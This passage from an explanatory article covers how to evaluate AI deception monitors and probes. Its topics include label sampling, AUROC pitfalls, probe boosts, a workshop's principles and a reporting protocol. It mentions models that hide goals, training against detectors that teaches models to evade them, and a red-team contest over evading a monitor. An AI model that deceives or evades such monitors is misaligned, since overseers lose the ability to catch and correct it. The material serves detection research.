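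estimated relevance × |its weight in system 1's score − its weight in system 2's score|

As in estimates of recall, the evaluator divides each label by the chance of drawing it, so the estimated difference has no systematic error. An older approach used the average of the two weights instead of their difference. With the chance of deception taken from the table of flags, that approach would put two thirds of the labels on the 300 transcripts that both monitors flag, and those transcripts can't affect the comparison of A and B.

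Schnabel and colleagues compared the two approaches on pairs of systems with similar scores. With the same number of labels, the new approach had about a quarter of the other's variance on TREC-8 data and a ninth on synthetic data. Across all their experiments, it generally cut the number of labels needed by at least half.

The best design for comparing A and B would sample only from the 1,400 transcripts that exactly one of them flags. Even then, reading a random 200 of those flagged only by A and 200 of those flagged only by B would leave a margin of error of about 19 positives on the difference between the groups, when each group contains only 20. With so few positives, the evaluator should read all 1,400.

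Labels chosen to compare two monitors are poorly suited to a later comparison with a third, because nobody has read what the third monitor flags outside those 1,400. Schnabel and colleagues suggest giving every item a small extra chance of selection, which makes the labels more useful for later systems but less efficient for the current comparison.

### Which measure should decide?

The comparison so far has used one threshold per monitor, but many studies of deception monitors compare AUROCs, which cover every threshold, including many that would flag more transcripts than reviewers could check. Two invented monitors illustrate the problem. Monitor D scores half of the positives above every honest transcript and can't distinguish the other half from honest ones. Monitor E's scores for positives and honest transcripts follow bell curves of equal width, with the curve for positives centered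 somewhat higher.

| | Monitor D | Monitor E |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Recall at a 0.1% false positive rate | 50.1% | 10.1% |
| Recall at a 1% false positive rate | 50.5% | 30.4% |
| Recall at a 10% false positive rate | 55.0% | 70.2% |

E has a much higher AUROC than D, but is better only at thresholds that flag thousands of honest transcripts. In the invented traffic, a false positive rate of 10% means 9,990 false alarms, which take 200 hours to read. At a rate of 1%, the reading takes about 20 hours, and D catches 20 more of the 100 positives than E does.

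A monitor with an excellent AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probe on the two model organisms that deny the same hidden goal, and its AUROC was 99.5%. At its threshold, the probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the true denials. At those rates, it would produce 94 hits and 2,997 false alarms on the invented traffic.

AUROC is still worth reporting. Calibration mistakes like the one in the 2025 probe's code don't affect it, and a few unnoticed positives among the negatives hardly change it. It is also more precise on a small test set. With 40 positives and plenty of negatives, E's AUROC would have a margin of error of about 5 points, compared with about 14 for its recall at a 1% false positive rate.

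A monitor's AUROC also depends on how researchers pool the scores. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, points out that calculating AUROC within each conversation and then averaging effectively allows a different threshold for every conversation. Suppose that a monitor gives honest coding transcripts a score of 1 and deceptive ones 2, while honest emails score 3 and deceptive ones 4. Its AUROC is 100% within each group, but only 75% when equal numbers of all four kinds are pooled, because every honest email outscores every deceptive coding transcript. A developer can use the within-group AUROC to check whether the scores separate honest from deceptive text of the same kind, and the pooled AUROC to check whether a single threshold could do so across both groups.

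Verification bias can also distort a paired comparison of AUROCs. *Bias in trials comparing paired continuous tests can cause researchers to choose the wrong screening modality* analyses a medical trial in which every patient takes two screening tests, and those with two normal results get no biopsy, only a period of follow-up that may miss the disease. For monitors, the risk is greatest when one had a looser threshold while the evaluator was collecting flags, because more of the positives it ranks highly would then have reached assessors.

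Recall at a fixed false positive rate is closer to the developer's decision, but it needs many negatives. With 1,000 honest transcripts, the threshold for a 0.1% rate depends on a single transcript. Precision at a review budget, the share of positives among the k highest-scoring transcripts, takes the least labeling because only those k transcripts need labels. Its value changes with the base rate, so it is useful for choosing a monitor for particular traffic but misleading when carried over from one dataset to another. A team that can read 1,000 transcripts a week should choose the monitor with more positives among its 1,000 highest-scoring transcripts, and should also report recall at several false positive rates and AUROC.

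### Recognising a case and getting it right

A monitor's score depends on how closely the negatives resemble the positives, whichever measure is used. Denamganaï's study shows how large this effect can be, though it tests a natural language autoencoder, a tool for describing activations rather than detecting deception. The autoencoder consists of two models. One writes an English explanation of a model's activations, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from that explanation. Developers hope people can monitor a model by reading the explanations.

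Denamganaï used the reconstructing model as a stand-in for a human reader, and scored each explanation by how closely its reconstruction matched the real activations. The original explanation scored higher than explanations of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then compared it with copies in which another model had changed a single claim, for example from "trademark" to "copyright". The original scored higher only 60.2% of the time, with a 95% interval of 47% to 73%, so the result is consistent with chance.

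This might happen because the training rewards explanations that allow a good reconstruction, and one wrong detail barely affects the reconstruction. On average, a false claim increased the reconstruction's error by 0.06 degrees, while a light rewording that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees. Substituting another conversation's explanation increased it by 23.86 degrees.

These results come from one small released autoencoder and 35 conversations. They also assume that the original explanation was true. If some of the original claims were wrong, there was no reason to expect the original to beat the altered version in those cases, and they would push the result towards chance.

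Because a monitor may detect only the subject of a lie, we can fairly safely infer that evaluators should report separate scores for closely matched negatives, such as the same denial made by a model for which it is true. Two monitors that score equally on easy negatives may score very differently on matched ones.

### What a probe adds to a text monitor

A developer can often run both a text monitor and a probe instead of choosing between them, and then needs to know how much the probe adds. In 2025 Avi Parrack, Carlo Leonardo Attubato and Stefan Heimersheim proposed measuring this as the black-to-white boost, the improvement in a text monitor's performance when it is also given the probe's scores.

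A probe's own recall and precision can be a bad guide to how much it adds to an existing monitor. Monitor B adds 20 positives to the 60 that A catches, but another probe with the same recall and precision as B might share 55 positives with A and add only five. The comparison should also keep the amount of reading equal. Running A and B together means reading 1,700 flagged transcripts, so the pair should be compared with A alone at a threshold low enough to flag 1,700. B's net contribution is 15 positives if the 700 extra transcripts A flags contain five, and zero if they contain 20.

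Denamganaï reports that Parrack and colleagues found a weak boost from the extra scores overall, but a drop in performance on the only dataset where the visible text settles whether the answer is true. Extra scores can therefore make a text monitor worse, presumably because the monitor gives them too much weight. Hollinsworth and colleagues count the same study among those in which probes did at least as well as text monitors. Both descriptions may be right, because a probe that performs well alone can still add little if it catches the same cases as the text monitor. Hollinsworth and colleagues also mention a study in which an AI agent that audits other models did no better with access to a model's internals.

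Denamganaï's general explanation is that a monitor that reads both the transcript and the activations can outperform one that reads only the transcript on questions the transcript doesn't settle, such as what the model was planning. An ideal reader would gain nothing from the activations on questions the transcript does settle, but a real text monitor may overlook something in the text that a probe could flag.

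A boost from the probe can be completely missed if every known positive came from the text monitor's flags, or if assessors saw only the text. To measure it fairly, evaluators need labels for the probe's own flags and, for introspective lies, evidence from outside the transcript.

### What researchers agreed to require

In February 2026 the AI safety organisation FAR.AI invited about 25 researchers to San Francisco to discuss detecting deception. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026) lists five principles that participants considered essential for any serious paper or deployment:

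1. Explain what counts as ground truth and how it was established.
2. Document the assumptions that would have to stay true for the method to keep working.
3. Test whether the method works on data unlike its training data.
4. Specify exactly what the method is meant to detect, such as deceptive intent or statements the model knows are false.
5. Describe the inputs used in the test, including whether the model wrote them itself and whether someone told it to deceive.

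The votes on some of the proposed principles show where agreement ended.

| Principle | Must-have | Nice to have | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptability to new models and system designs | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Transfer to other data | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| Balance of false positives and false negatives | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Known failures | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| Performance across model capability levels | 5 | 10 | 0 |
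| Resources required | 2 | 12 | 1 |
| Robustness to optimisation pressure | 2 | 5 | 9 |

Optimisation pressure means training a model against the detector, which may teach the model to evade it. Most voters wanted to drop this principle, and one group wrote "we would like to kill this one". They argued that it was a major research question of its own and too much to expect from every paper on a new method. But when another group ranked about 30 ideas for evaluations, its favourite was a contest in which one team trains a model to do a secret task without setting off the other team's monitor.

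These positions are compatible if the contest is the most informative test but too demanding to require of everyone. The contest matters most to developers who want to use a detector during training. *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* (Cundy, 2025) describes experiments in which training with an accurate detector made models overwhelmingly honest, while training with a poor one made more than 80% of responses deceptive. One participant suggested that authors simply state whether they claim their method is safe to train against, which seems a sensible minimum. Two monitors that perform equally well on current traffic may differ greatly after such training, so readers should be told if this hasn't been tested.

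### A reporting protocol

The five essential principles don't cover how many of a monitor's flags assessors have read, so the following protocol adds this. It is inferred from the search research and the calculations above, and no one has tested it as a whole on deception monitors.

1. Before labelling, write down the definition of deception and the review budget, and set every monitor's threshold to flag the same number of transcripts.
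2. Pool the flags from every monitor and hide which monitor supplied which. If there isn't time to read them all, start with those that only one monitor flagged.
3. Read a random sample from outside the pool and record each transcript's chance of selection.
4. Have at least two assessors label the pool independently, and score the monitors under each assessor's labels. Give assessors any outside evidence about the model's beliefs.
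5. Rescore each monitor after removing the positives that only it supplied, to show how a newcomer like it would fare.
6. Report an interval with every score and the share of each monitor's flags that nobody has judged.

For A and B, the main results might look like this. The 3,000 transcripts sampled from outside the pool contained no positives.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Flags left unjudged | 0% | 0% |
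| Precision, assessor X (95% interval) | 6% (4.7% to 7.6%) | 6% (4.7% to 7.6%) |
| Recall, assessor X, allowing for missed positives | 34% to 75% | 34% to 75% |
| Positives only this monitor caught, assessor X | 20 | 20 |
| Positives only this monitor caught, assessor Y | 34 | 6 |
| Recall on the pool, assessor X | 75% | 75% |
| The same, without this monitor's unique positives | 67% | 67% |

One assessor would need 94 hours to read the pool and the random sample, and another would need 34 hours to read the pool, for a total of 128 hours. The first row would show how much the score of a later monitor, C, depends on guesses. If C flagged 1,000 transcripts and 600 of them were outside the pool, its unjudged share would be 60%, and someone would have to read those 600 before comparing C with A or B.
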